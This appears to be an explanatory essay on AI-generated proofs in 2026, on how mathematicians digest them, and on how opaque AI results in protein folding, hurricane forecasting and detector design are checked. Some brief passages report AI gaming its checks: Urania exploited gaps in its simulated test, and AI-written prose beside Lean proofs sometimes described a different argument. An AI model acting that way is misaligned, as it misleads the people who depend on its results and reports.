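The remainder appears m times in the upper estimate, once for each lift, just as each solution counts 20 times in Stepanov's method. Dividing by m corresponds to dividing 1,000 by 20. This division also explains why the chain should have about √x lifts. With only about x^(1/3) lifts, the same argument would rule out only zeros with real part above 2/3. A chain much longer than √x with errors just as small can't exist, because it would rule out the zeros that really are on the line.

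The lower estimate is the main arithmetic step in the proof. Every nonzero whole number has size at least 1, and a much more elaborate version of this fact keeps the determinant from being too small. Liu's proof of the estimate takes up roughly 330 of the paper's 700 or so pages, while the step from the prime sum to the zeros takes about seven.

### From code to something people can read

Terence Tao uses the word "digestion" for the work of turning a correct proof into one that people can explain, teach and build on. This work began at once for the Riemann hypothesis. Rubinstein posted a 164-page guide on 21 November and a 265-page version the next day, which he wrote with Claude and two other AI systems. The guide shows that the Riemann hypothesis follows from the bound on the prime sum. But it reduces the bound to thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove, and relies on the Lean code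 for them.

On the day after the certification, people could read the analytic part of the argument, but most of the new mathematics existed only as code. The proof was in grade 2 (excessive length) of the four grades of "beyond human understanding". It was not yet in grade 3, which requires someone to understand each part, because nobody had read most of them. On 24 November, three mathematicians proposed an open online collaboration to produce a readable proof. That day, The Register quoted Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that something nobody understands is not a proof.

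On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, released a rewritten Lean proof of the same theorems. It came in a compact edition of about 76,000 lines of code and a more readable one of about 300,000. With comments and blank lines, the compact edition is 112,827 lines, still about 150 times shorter than the original. Rubinstein ran it through six kernels, and all six accepted it after five hours.

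At ten seconds a line, a person could read the 76,000 lines of the compact edition in a little over five weeks, so the proof no longer belonged to grade 2 five days after it appeared. The theorem did not require most of the original length, which came from how Alpöge and Claude first wrote the proof. In his note, Alpöge had predicted that the argument would become massively simpler, probably at once. But dense Lean code is hard to read even for experts, and someone who confirmed every line might still not see why the argument works.

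Sernau's version also makes it less likely that the original exploited an undiscovered fault in the kernels. When Kiran Gopinathan shortened the false Collatz proof in July, it reduced to a bare contradiction. If the Riemann proof had relied on a similar trick, shortening it would probably have ended the same way.

Liu's written proof followed on 27 November. It covered only the original hypothesis at first, and Liu later extended it to the generalized one. It relies on published mathematics and doesn't use the Lean code to fill gaps, so it is the first account to cover in full the lower estimate, which Rubinstein's guide had left as assumptions. The kernels have not checked Liu's prose, so it could contain mistakes even though the theorem is true. Liu thanks a reader for finding one error.

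Liu's paper moved the proof to something like grade 3. The argument draws on analytic number theory, theta lifts, Galois representations and crystalline representations, and few people are expert in all of these. A specialist can now check the part in their own field and take the rest on trust. It is harder to tell whether anyone understands the whole proof. Liu is an obvious candidate, but used GPT-6.2 and Claude for drafting, reasoning and checking, and a reader can't tell from the text how much of it Liu could explain without them.

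People were adapting the proof's method within nine days. On 29 November Liu and the company Axiom independently released papers that extend the result to Dedekind zeta functions, which play the role of the zeta function in larger number systems. Their papers cover two important classes of these systems. Both use the determinant of theta lifts, but they reach the general result by different routes. In the past, an extension like this would have been strong evidence that the people who produced it understood the original proof, but the evidence is weaker now because an AI system can do part of the adapting.

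So far, there is no evidence that the proof belongs in grade 4, where people could never form the necessary concepts. Human mathematicians developed theta lifts, Galois representations and the other tools in Liu's paper, most of them decades ago, though the long chain may count as a new idea.

The proof could reach grade 1, where people can follow a result they could not have found, if specialists can work through Liu's text or write a shorter one. Hundreds of mathematicians crowded into the main lecture theatre in Cambridge when the number theorist Jack Thorne lectured on the proof on 1 December, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. An hour is enough to explain the prime sum, the chain of √x lifts and the two estimates, but the 330 pages behind the lower estimate will take much longer.

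## Do people catch up with proofs they could not follow at first?

The Riemann proof went from unreadable code to a written argument in a week. Computers have been producing proofs that nobody could follow in full since 1976, so we can compare it with fifty years of earlier cases. People understood why some of those theorems are true within a few weeks, but after decades they still don't understand why others are. The length of the original proof is a poor guide to how long understanding will take.

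### Searches too long to read

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map. Their strategy is easy to follow. Suppose some map needs five colours, and take one with as few countries as possible. It can't contain a country with only three neighbours, because we could merge that country into a neighbour, colour the smaller map with four colours, then put the country back and give it a colour that none of its neighbours has. Appel and Haken listed nearly two thousand arrangements of countries and showed that the smallest map would have to contain at least one of them. A computer then ruled out every arrangement on the list by a more elaborate version of the same trick, so no map needs five colours.

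Their paper had 139 pages, not counting the computer's part. In *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, the mathematician Alexander Gamburd quotes Haken telling a congress in Helsinki two years later that the computer could print the full proof, "perhaps on 30,000 pages; but who wanted to see it?" In the 1990s Neil Robertson and three colleagues cut the list to 633 arrangements, and Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof in 2005. There is still no proof a person could check by hand. Mathematicians can explain why the theorem follows if every arrangement passes the test, but they know that every arrangement passes only because computers have checked.

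The Erdős discrepancy problem looks more encouraging. It concerns infinite rows of numbers, each +1 or −1. You can choose any step, such as 3, and add up the 3rd, 6th, 9th numbers and so on, stopping anywhere. Erdős conjectured that no row keeps all these totals within a fixed distance of zero, however large that distance is.

With a limit of 1, a row of twelve numbers is too long, and the proof takes a paragraph. After an even number of terms the total is even, so it must be zero, and each successive pair of terms must cancel. The 5th and 6th numbers are then opposites, and so are the 9th and 10th. Stepping by 5 makes the 5th and 10th opposites, so the 9th equals the 5th and is the opposite of the 6th. But the 12th number is the opposite of both the 6th (stepping by 6) and the 9th (stepping by 3), so the 6th and 9th must be equal, which is a contradiction.

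Boris Konev and Alexei Lisitsa needed a computer to settle the case with a limit of 2. In 2014 they used a SAT solver, a program that searches for a way to satisfy a long list of true-or-false conditions. It found a row of 1,160 numbers that stays within the limit and proved that no row of 1,161 does. The proof took up 13 gigabytes, which they later cut to 850 megabytes. In September 2015 Tao proved the conjecture for every limit, in an ordinary paper that specialists could read.

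People caught up with the theorem in under two years, but not with the computer's proof. Tao's argument shows that every limit must eventually fail, but it doesn't explain why a limit of 2 fails at exactly 1,161. The computer search is still the only proof of that exact number.

The same may be true of an even longer proof from 2016. The numbers 3, 4 and 5 form a Pythagorean triple, because 9 + 16 = 25. Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek asked how far one can colour the whole numbers red and blue without giving all three members of any triple the same colour. They found that this can be done up to 7,824 but no further. A colouring that works up to 7,824 fits on a few pages, and anyone can check it. The proof that no colouring works up to 7,825 took up about 200 terabytes. Someone who read a fifty-character line every ten seconds would need more than five million years of full-time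 work to read it.

Nobody has found a readable proof that the limit is 7,825, and perhaps none exists. The search method and each of its steps are simple. There may be no further reason why the colouring fails at that number, in which case people already understand everything there is to understand about it.

### A proof in 500 articles

Even without computers, a proof can become too long for any one person to understand. The original classification of finite simple groups runs to roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians, according to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026). One gap stayed open until 2004, and closing it took another 1,221 pages. Specialists understood their own parts, but Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes the classification as something "that no human had fully understood". That puts it in grade 3 of the four grades.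 Group theorists have been writing a shorter version of the proof since the 1990s, and many of the original authors have retired or died.

In October 2026 Axiom announced that its AI agents had formalized the proof in 24 days, in 43.1 million lines of Lean. The agents found 34 places where the published argument needed more than a trivial correction. The most serious was in the Unbalanced Group Theorem, for which Cureton, Ilin and colleagues describe taking a different route in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*. Mathematicians can now be much more confident that the classification is correct, but they don't understand it much better, except perhaps in the places that needed repair.

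### The AI proofs of 2026

In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, another of Erdős's problems. The conjecture concerns how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart among n points on a flat surface. A square grid with unit spacing gives about two pairs per point, but a finer grid can give more. If the spacing is 1/√65, a point is one unit away from any point 8 columns and 1 row from it, since 64 + 1 = 65, and from any point 7 columns and 4 rows from it, since 49 + 16 = 65. Each point away from the edges has 16 such partners when we count every direction, which gives about 8 pairs per point. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement gives many more pairs than grids like this. More exactly, for any exponent above 1, however close to 1, the number of pairs should eventually stay below n to that power as n grows. The model showed that this is false for some exponent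 above 1.

Mathematicians understood this result quickly. Avigad and colleagues cite it as one that a company handled well, because it added to understanding and other mathematicians built on it. Will Sawin, one of those mathematicians, told Gizmodo that OpenAI's argument was an informal proof that someone could eventually formalize. Being informal may have helped, because people had to read the argument to find out whether it was right.

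Some AI proofs are also short. The cycle double cover conjecture is about networks of points and lines in which no single line is the only link between two parts. The conjecture is that we can always choose loops in such a network so that every line lies on exactly two of them, just as every edge of a cube lies on the borders of exactly two faces. GPT-5.6 Sol proved it after people had tried for more than half a century, and the mathematician Noga Alon told Scientific American that the proof was surprisingly short.

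OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations was much harder to read. The company announced it on 8 September, with 166 pages of text and 616,000 lines of Lean that some ten thousand software agents had produced in 88 hours. In mid-October Avigad and colleagues saw little doubt that the result was correct but found the text "mostly incomprehensible". The basic approach was not new and came from Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. Gamburd adds that Tristan Buckmaster, who had used similar ideas with Alpöge on a related problem, explained the main ones to Tao in a half-hour phone call. So the proof seems hard to read mostly because of how the text presents the argument, and Gamburd thinks people can presumably still read it.

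In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts. *Primes between 8th powers?* (2026) calls most of them "unreadable" and says a journal would probably reject them without review. OpenAI had to correct twelve and withdraw three, and the Xena Project notes that the withdrawn papers had no Lean code. Even if all the papers were clear, having two specialists spend a month on each would take about 120 person-years.

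Even an expert who has worked on the same problem may need time to understand a proof. The computer scientist Henry Yuen had spent years on quantum parallel repetition, which concerns games where two separated players share entangled particles and answer a referee's questions. Suppose the players can win a game at most three-quarters of the time. If the referee plays 20 copies at once, their chance of winning all of them should be about 0.3% (3/4 multiplied by itself 20 times). But the players can let their answer in one copy depend on the questions in the others, which might help them. In 2016 Yuen proved that the chance falls at least as fast as an inverse power of the number of copies, and an OpenAI model later proved that it falls exponentially. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen presumes that the model's proof is correct but expects to need some time to digest it. The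 proof starts where his own paper stopped and then uses tricks that are "probably known, in some collective fashion," to specialists in two other fields.

The quasi-Riemann hypothesis, the best-known result in the October release, went better. Mathematicians had known since 1896 that the zeta function has no zeros with real part 1, but they couldn't rule out zeros with real parts arbitrarily close to 1. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis is that no zero has a real part above some fixed number less than 1. OpenAI's manuscripts gave a bound of 7/8 and, in a separate argument, 11/12. The full Riemann hypothesis, which lowers the bound to 1/2, followed in November.

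Experts had worked through the argument within two weeks, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). The proof connected old concepts, though number theorists had long expected to need new ones. It relied partly on techniques from Alexander Dunn and Maksym Radziwiłł, who were therefore unusually well placed to read it. *Zero-free half-planes for Hecke $L$-functions over number fields and Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) cites an improvement dated 12 October, six days after the release.

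Still, people who can follow a proof and even improve it have more work to do. On 23 October, Georgia Tech's *Dunn’s Research Contributes to OpenAI’s Proof of the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis* quoted Dunn, who believed the 11/12 manuscript was correct, as still "seeking to understand what makes the model's arguments work".

In early November the startup Physical Superintelligence announced a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which Aaronson and Andris Ambainis made in 2009. The conjecture is that if the value of a low-degree polynomial always lies between 0 and 1 and varies noticeably, at least one of its inputs must have a noticeable effect. An election doesn't have to work this way. If 1,001 people vote yes or no by tossing coins, the result could go either way, but each voter has only about a 2.5% chance of deciding it.

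This matters for quantum computing because, when a quantum computer reads only a few bits of its data, its probability of answering "yes" is a low-degree polynomial in those bits. An ordinary computer can read the most influential bit, put its value into the polynomial and repeat. On most inputs, this gives a good estimate of the quantum computer's answer without exponentially more reads. Aaronson reported on his blog in November that human experts had gone through the proof and understood it.

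| Result | Established | Length of that proof | Have people understood it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four colour theorem | 1976 | 139 pages and nearly 2,000 computer-checked cases | The strategy, but not the cases |
| Erdős discrepancy, limit 2 | 2014 | 13 gigabytes | The general theorem in 2015, but not the number 1,161 |
| Pythagorean triples | 2016 | About 200 terabytes | The method, but not the number 7,825 |
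| Finite simple groups | 2004, formalized in 2026 | About 15,000 pages | In parts |
| Unit distance | May 2026 | Ordinary paper | Yes, and others have built on it |
| Navier–Stokes | September 2026 | 166 pages and 616,000 lines | Mostly not, as of mid-October |
| Quasi-Riemann | October 2026 | Ordinary papers | Largely, in about two weeks |
| Aaronson–Ambainis | November 2026 | Proof with a Lean certificate | Yes, within weeks |

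Whether people catch up seems to depend more on whether a proof uses ideas that specialists already have than on its length. Dunn called the quasi-Riemann proof "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas", and he and Radziwiłł could recognize their own work in it. People have been unable to follow the computer searches for longest, and those may contain no idea to find. Proofs by people also tend to get shorter once others have worked on them. Emanuel Lasker took 98 pages in 1905 to prove a theorem in algebra that now takes less than one, and Heisuke Hironaka's 216-page proof from 1964 about smoothing out singular shapes now takes 10 or 20.

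However, the quick successes of 2026 are not a fair sample, because they were famous results that experts dropped other work to read. Most of the 722 manuscripts will never get that kind of attention, and even a simple proof can stay beyond people's understanding if nobody tries to read it.

### Why machine proofs are hard to read

Gamburd blames training. A company can run a proof checker on millions of attempts at almost no cost and reward those that pass. A human reader might need a week for one proof, so, in Gamburd's words, "the reader's verdict is not a reward at all". Mathematicians have usually been under pressure to produce proofs people can follow, because they had to keep the argument in their own heads and then get it past a referee.

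This explains why a system would produce proofs without regard for readability. Its proofs can still be readable, since the checker accepts short, clear proofs as well as long ones. A system with the same kind of training produced a short proof of the cycle double cover conjecture.

The way a machine searches probably also makes its proofs harder to follow. Gamburd quotes an August survey by the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who credited AI's successes to its wide knowledge and its ability to explore many paths that people would think unlikely to work. A proof found this way can combine tools from more fields than any one reader knows, and there may have been no hunch behind it for a reader to reconstruct.

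People are also responsible for some of the bad writing. Quanta Magazine reports that Alpöge took the blame for the confusing write-up of another of his results, which he had been too excited to explain properly. Phillip Engel of the University of Illinois in Chicago then wrote a clearer account.

In *Studying proof data with proof theory*, Aryal (2026) measured one way machine proofs differ from human ones, which is how well they use intermediate claims, or lemmas. Lemmas can shorten a proof enormously. The logician George Boolos found an example whose proof takes a few pages with a handful of lemmas, but without them would be too long to write down in the physical universe.

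Suppose an argument of 10 steps occurs three times in a proof. Writing it out each time takes 30 steps. Proving it once as a lemma takes 14 steps, with 10 for the argument, one to name the lemma and three to refer to it. Using a lemma only once makes the proof two steps longer.

Aryal chose 96 of OpenAI's 524 Lean projects at random and compared their proofs with Mathlib's. A program worked out the size of each proof in three forms:

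1. With no lemmas at all, so that every argument appears in full wherever the proof needs it.
2. With only those of the author's lemmas that save space.
3. With a lemma for every repeated passage that is worth naming, whether or not the author had named it.

If these sizes are 80, 40 and 20 steps, the author halved the proof once when two halvings were possible, and so realized 50% of the available compression. (In general, Aryal uses logarithms and adds up the savings over all the proofs before dividing.) OpenAI's model realized 31% over about 26,000 proofs, and Mathlib's authors realized 73% over about 143,000.

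Some of that gap comes from tactics, small programs that fill in routine steps, because they write long, repetitive passages that authors can't reorganize. In proofs that don't use such automation, the figures are 55% and 86%. Mathlib is also unusually polished. Human research code not edited to that standard realized 61% overall, but 82% without automation. OpenAI's proofs also had more useless lemmas. Lemmas made 40% of these proofs longer, compared with 13% in Mathlib and 26% in the human research code.

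Better lemmas would shorten most proofs only a little. On Aryal's figures, good lemmas would shorten the average OpenAI proof by about 8%, while the model's own lemmas shorten it by about 2%. For Mathlib, the figures are about 3% and 2%. Making the Navier–Stokes proof 6% shorter would not make it much easier to follow. When Sernau and Claude rewrote the Riemann code, it became about 150 times shorter, which is far more than removing repetition within each proof normally achieves.

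Aryal's method also counts only exact repetitions. Mathematicians usually state a lemma in general form and then apply it to different cases, and the program can't detect when an author has missed a chance to do that. General lemmas probably help readers the most. So the measurement is good evidence that AI proofs are less well organized than human ones, but it doesn't show how much harder they are to understand.

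### Can AI do the explaining?

Developers can train a system to shorten proofs, because a program can count steps. Aryal mentions ProofOptimizer, a 2025 system that more than halved the length of proofs of competition problems. Clarity is harder to reward, because a shorter proof may be denser, and a person has to judge whether it is clearer.

AI systems have nevertheless written some very clear proofs. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, the mathematician Ravi Vakil describes a proof by a system built on Google's Gemini as elegant and beautifully written. Vakil and two colleagues could follow it line by line, and they noticed a structure in it that they hadn't seen before. They then worked out how a much more general argument should go and asked the system to fill in the details. Their ability to extend the idea themselves is good evidence that they understood it.

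People and AI can also share the work. *Proof of the Quasi Riemann Hypothesis using $\mathbb Q[i]$* (2026) gives a shorter and more readable argument than OpenAI's. The author had the idea, GPT-6.1 Sol wrote the first proof, and the author improved it. Its bound of 599/600 is much weaker than OpenAI's 7/8, but it keeps the surprising part, that any number below 1 works. Anthropic had two of its mathematicians study a paper in which Claude raised the proportion of zeta zeros known to satisfy the Riemann hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. They wrote a short note on the proof for experts, and Avigad and colleagues praise this work too.

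Sometimes an AI system gives a result without an explanation, and people have to work one out themselves. In October 2025 a group of mathematicians used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that writes and improves programs, to study the ways of shuffling a deck of cards. The system produced about 50 lines of code. Jordan Ellenberg noticed that the code shrank to about five lines when the number of cards was a power of two, such as 16. When the group worked out what those lines did, they found high-dimensional cubes in a structure that mathematicians had studied for fifty years. They had not asked AlphaEvolve to look for cubes, and its output did not identify them.

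An AI's explanation can also fail to help people understand a proof. OpenAI released a document about its model's reasoning on parallel repetition, and Yuen found it "interesting but opaque". A fluent but wrong explanation could be worse, because a reader might believe it. Lean can check the proof, but no similar program can check the prose beside it, which may describe a different argument, as Bastounis and colleagues found.

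Readers can still test whether an explanation has worked by trying to use the idea without the AI. Someone who has understood why no row of twelve numbers keeps every total within 1 can explain that the argument fails for eleven because it needs the twelfth number to reach a contradiction. A number theorist could test their understanding of a long proof by dropping one of its assumptions and predicting which step will fail.

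## How can a discovery about the physical world be checked if nobody understands it?

People check claims about the physical world by comparing them with what happens, and they can often do this without knowing how anyone arrived at the claim. If a machine predicts on Tuesday that a storm will come ashore at a particular town on Friday morning, anyone can find out on Friday whether it was right. No program can prove such a forecast from axioms, whereas a number theorist can use Lean to check a proof she cannot follow.

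### What takes the place of proof

Forecasters have to commit to a prediction before anyone knows the result, because it is easy to find a formula that fits results already known. For example, any ten measurements taken at different times lie exactly on some polynomial curve of degree nine or less, so a perfect fit to those ten is no evidence for the curve, but a correct prediction of the eleventh would be.

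Each correct prediction adds some confidence, but even a long run of them cannot give certainty. Suppose a method has passed 300 tests in a row. If it failed 1% of the time, it would have had only about a 5% chance of passing them all, so its failure rate is probably lower. Passing more tests would lower the likely rate further, but never to zero.

This estimate also assumes that future cases will resemble the tests. Suppose the 300 tests were storm forecasts, and only five of the storms turned suddenly. A method that fails on 40% of sudden turns would still have about an 8% chance of passing all five. So the 300 successes, though good evidence about ordinary storms, are weak evidence about storms that turn suddenly.

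Other people also need to repeat the work or re-examine the data. In 2023 a robotic laboratory called A-Lab ran 355 experiments in 17 days and reported making 41 new materials, according to Malone, in *AI's black box problem*. The chemists Leslie Schoop and Robert Palgrave and their colleagues later re-examined the X-ray data and concluded that none of the 41 was new. They thought the software that identified the products had often mistaken known compounds for new ones.

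If the discovery is a design, people can build it and see whether it works. Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work* describes how the physicist Mario Krenn's group used software to look for a better way to entangle two particles of light that have never met. Entangled particles share a single quantum state, so measurements on them are linked. The software's layout looked nothing like the standard one from 1993, and Krenn was convinced it was wrong. His group then confirmed it mathematically, and in December 2024 a team in Nanjing reported that they had built the experiment and that it worked. The physicists understood the design by then, but the experiment would have worked even if they hadn't.

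### Protein structures

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Measuring one shape in a laboratory can take years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Researchers had tried for decades to predict shapes from the order of the amino acids.

Researchers who predict protein shapes test their methods in a contest called CASP, held every two years. The organizers collect proteins whose shapes laboratories have measured but not published, or are about to measure, so nobody can look up the answers or adjust a method to fit them. Teams submit their predictions, and independent assessors compare them with the measurements.

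For the main score, assessors lay the predicted shape over the measured one. They calculate what percentage of the amino acids are within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their measured positions, then average the four percentages. An ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre, roughly the size of an atom. If the percentages are 70, 92, 98 and 100, the score is 90, which means the prediction is about as accurate as a laboratory measurement.

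Google DeepMind's AlphaFold came top of the contest in 2018, but Pushmeet Kohli, who leads DeepMind's science programme, acknowledges in *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed* (2026) that it was not accurate enough to be useful to scientists. In 2020 its successor, AlphaFold 2, had a median score of 92.4, and 87 on the hardest group of proteins. Kohli calls the problem essentially solved. He has an interest in saying so, but the contest was blind and DeepMind did not do the scoring.

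Biologists can study a predicted shape as they would a measured one, and can often see why it is stable. But they can't follow how the network got from the chain to the shape, and its prediction doesn't describe the steps a real chain goes through as it folds. DeepMind has published predictions for more than 200 million proteins. Laboratories have measured well under 1% as many, so confidence in most of the predicted shapes depends on how similar they are to the shapes that were tested. AlphaFold 2 usually gives only one shape for a protein that switches between several. Kohli's list of open questions includes how proteins move and what they do.

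### Hurricane forecasts

Traditional hurricane models use supercomputers to solve the equations that govern air and heat. DeepMind's WeatherNext learned from nearly 20 terabytes of global atmospheric data and the records of almost 5,000 storms instead of using those equations. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) reports that WeatherNext's three-day forecasts are about as accurate as earlier models' two-day ones.

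DeepMind based that comparison on past storms. This is a weaker test than live forecasting, because developers can try several versions of a model when they already know what happened. A referee for the journal *Nature* had separately checked live forecasts from a version of the model. According to the *Peer Review File* (2026), the referee considered this a much harder test and found that the model still beat existing models at predicting how strong storms would become.

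*The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports results from another live test, the 2026 season up to 6 September in the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific. DeepMind's model predicted where a storm would be in five days with errors up to 30% smaller than those of the US National Hurricane Center, whose forecasters were already using the model. The two were about equally accurate on storm strength, and a method that blends several models and corrects their biases predicted strength better than either.

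When Hurricane Isaias approached the Gulf coast in October, the main physics-based systems predicted a landfall too far west and at least 24 hours too late. Three days ahead, DeepMind's forecast was within a few hours of the actual landfall time and closest to the actual location, Destin, Florida, according to Lowry's *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (2026). But Meszaros (2026), in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, reports that DeepMind predicted the storm's strength less accurately than the center's blended forecast did.

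James Franklin, a former branch chief at the hurricane center, compiled the season's scores, and a company founded by Wallace Hogsett analysed Isaias. Google DeepMind lists a James Franklin and a Wallace Hogsett as co-authors of its paper, so these scores may not be fully independent. But anyone with the forecasts and the storms' actual positions can recalculate them, so a lack of independence matters less here than it would for a claim that only Google DeepMind could check.

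Researchers at the French institute INRIA and the insurer AXA made a more independent comparison. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compared FGN, the type of network that WeatherNext uses, with the European weather centre's physics-based system. FGN forecast position better for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025, or roughly 37 of them. If each storm were a fair coin toss between the two systems, the chance of FGN winning at least 37 would be about one in 20 million. Luck is not a plausible explanation, even though storms in the same season are not completely independent and the comparison left out 12 others for which at least one system produced too few usable tracks.

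Chalumeau and colleagues also tested whether the forecasts made physical sense. Stronger storms generally have lower pressure at the centre, but the network's training scored each quantity at each place separately, so it might have combined winds and pressures that do not occur together. After allowing for the models' tendency to make winds too weak, the researchers found that wind and pressure varied together much as they do in the weather centre's data. People can therefore check a model's output for particular kinds of physical error without understanding how the model works.

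The models still have several known weaknesses:

- **Strength.** Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction*, describe a persistent tendency among AI models to underestimate it. The European centre's own AI model was so bad at this in 2025 that simple historical averages did better, though a correction cut its errors by a factor of three when the centre tried it on that year's storms.
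- **Consistency.** Dan Brown of the hurricane center told the news agency AFP that individual models can "wildly flip" from one run to the next, according to eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). People planning an evacuation need steadier advice, so forecasters blend models and change the official forecast gradually.
- **Unusual storms.** *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that an earlier model, Pangu-Weather, predicted typhoon tracks better than physics-based models overall but did badly on rare sudden turns.

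*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026) cites an experiment by Y. Qiang Sun and colleagues that shows how such a weakness can stay hidden. They trained one version of an AI weather model on all the available data and another on data without storms of category 3 or above. Both forecast everyday global weather about equally well, but the second could not accurately forecast category 5 storms. A version whose training data lacked strong storms from only one ocean region did better in that region, apparently because it had learned from storms elsewhere.

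Chalumeau and colleagues found that the newer models' advantage over the physics-based system was larger near cyclones than over the globe as a whole, so the evidence for these models goes beyond everyday weather. But a storm stronger than any on record would still test them in a new way. The Atlantic also provided few hard cases in 2026. NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026) counts ten named storms there and only one hurricane, Isaias, compared with seven hurricanes in an average year.

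Forecasters can't explain why WeatherNext works as well as it does. Its data points are 28 kilometres apart, and meteorologists had thought good forecasts of a storm's strength needed much finer detail. Google DeepMind calls this an open research question and has released the model so that others can study it.

### Gravitational-wave detectors

The LIGO observatory detects gravitational waves, which are ripples in space and time, by sending laser light along two four-kilometre arms and measuring tiny changes in their length. *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (Krenn, Drori and Adhikari, 2023) describes a program called Urania that searches for better designs. Urania starts with a grid of lasers, mirrors and other parts that has hundreds of adjustable numbers, such as how much light each mirror lets through. A simulator calculates how sensitive the detector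 would be, and Urania changes the numbers to increase that sensitivity.

After about 1.5 million hours of processor time, Urania had found more than 50 designs that beat Voyager, a proposed successor to LIGO. The team had first optimized Voyager's settings for the same frequencies, so the comparison was fair. The best design for studying what happens after two neutron stars merge was on average 4.1 times as sensitive as Voyager, so it could detect the same event from 4.1 times as far away. Because volume grows with the cube of distance, it might detect about 69 times as many such events.

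Rana Adhikari, one of the physicists, told Quanta Magazine that the early designs were "really not comprehensible by people". The team removed every part that made little difference to the sensitivity and spent months working out what the rest did. One design sent the light through an extra three-kilometre loop. This probably reduced noise by a method that Russian physicists had worked out decades earlier but nobody had tried.

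Krenn and colleagues explain three of the designs in detail. To get a simpler version of the neutron-star design that people can explain, they accepted half the sensitivity of the one Urania found.

Urania also exploited gaps in the simulated test. The simulator calculates sensitivity at 100 frequencies. When the team used fewer, Urania found designs that were extremely sensitive at exactly those frequencies and much less sensitive between them.

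Another problem appeared after the team had simplified the designs. The search had left out thermal noise, the jitter that heat causes in the mirrors' coatings, and in some designs this noise was unacceptably high. The physicists knew this was because some of the spaces between mirrors were very short, which forced the light into a small spot, and a small spot picks up more of the jitter. They raised the minimum distance between mirrors from ten centimetres to five metres and ran the optimization again.

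These results come from simulations of detectors that nobody has built. The simulator uses well-tested physics, but the team lists mirror control and tolerance to lost light among the questions that need more work. The entanglement experiment fits on a laboratory table, but a new gravitational-wave detector could take decades to build, so physicists have a stronger reason to understand a detector's design before they build it.

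### Is reliability enough?

The philosopher Paul Humphreys introduced the term "epistemic opacity" for processes like these. A process is epistemically opaque to someone who does not know all the steps that matter to whether its result is justified. It is *essentially* opaque to them if no one with their kind of mind could know all those steps.

Humphreys was writing about computer simulations, and his definition also covers traditional hurricane models. Meteorologists know the equations in those models, but nobody can follow the trillions of operations a supercomputer performs to solve them. For WeatherNext, meteorologists also have no short set of equations that explains what the operations are for. Releasing the model does not solve this problem, because people can read every number in the network without knowing what it contributes to a forecast.

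In 2018 the philosophers Juan Durán and Nico Formanek argued that people can be justified in trusting an opaque process if it is reliable, meaning that it gives correct results most of the time. Evidence of reliability can come from tests, a record of past successes and failures, and experts' judgement. Some physicists take a similar view, including David Sutherland of the University of Glasgow, who told Malone that reproducibility matters more to him than interpretability.

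The hurricane researcher Brian McNoldy told Meszaros that relying on DeepMind's model makes forecasters "a little uncomfortable", because they like to know why an answer is right. Without an explanation, nobody can tell from a good record where the method will stop working. In Sun's experiment, a model that couldn't handle the strongest storms scored almost the same on everyday weather as one that could.

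Defenders of reliability can reply that Sun and colleagues exposed this weakness by testing, without having to explain what happens inside the network. Methods that people understand also fail without warning, as the physics-based models did for Isaias. And people already rely on things they can't fully explain. Carter's example is metformin, a diabetes drug that doctors have prescribed for decades although nobody completely understands how it works.

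Somebody still has to decide what to test. Sun and colleagues removed the strong storms from the training data because they suspected that a network might depend on having seen similar ones. An explanation can suggest where to look for a weakness that people might otherwise discover only through a disaster. It can also suggest a repair, as it did for the detectors' thermal noise.

Philosophers still disagree about whether reliability alone justifies believing a method's results, but it seems enough in cases like those people have already tested. Explanations matter more when the cases are less familiar or the feedback is slower. Forecasters can check a five-day hurricane forecast within a week and compare it with physics-based models in the meantime. But when a drug causes harm after twenty years, or a forecast is for the climate in 2100, researchers can't learn from hundreds of quick failures.

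### Opaque models and theories nobody can follow

WeatherNext makes good predictions but does not produce an explicit theory. Another AI system might produce one that is too difficult for anyone to understand. Carter is mainly concerned with this second possibility.

In one mild example, the physicist Kyle Cranmer and his collaborators used machine learning to find a formula for the density of clumps of dark matter, the unseen material that makes up most of the matter in the universe. The formula fits the data better than one that people had devised. Anyone with the right training can read it and calculate with it, but Cranmer told Quanta Magazine that it is "lacking the story about how you get there".

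A theory might have ten thousand equations, from which a program could work out what any experiment in some field should show. No person could follow the calculations, but physicists could test the theory in ways they can't test an opaque model. They could use a proof checker to confirm that each prediction follows from the equations. They could also check whether the theory agrees with older laws where those work well, as general relativity agrees closely with Newton's theory when gravity is weak and objects move slowly. If a prediction failed, a program could list the equations it depended on, and one of those would probably be wrong.

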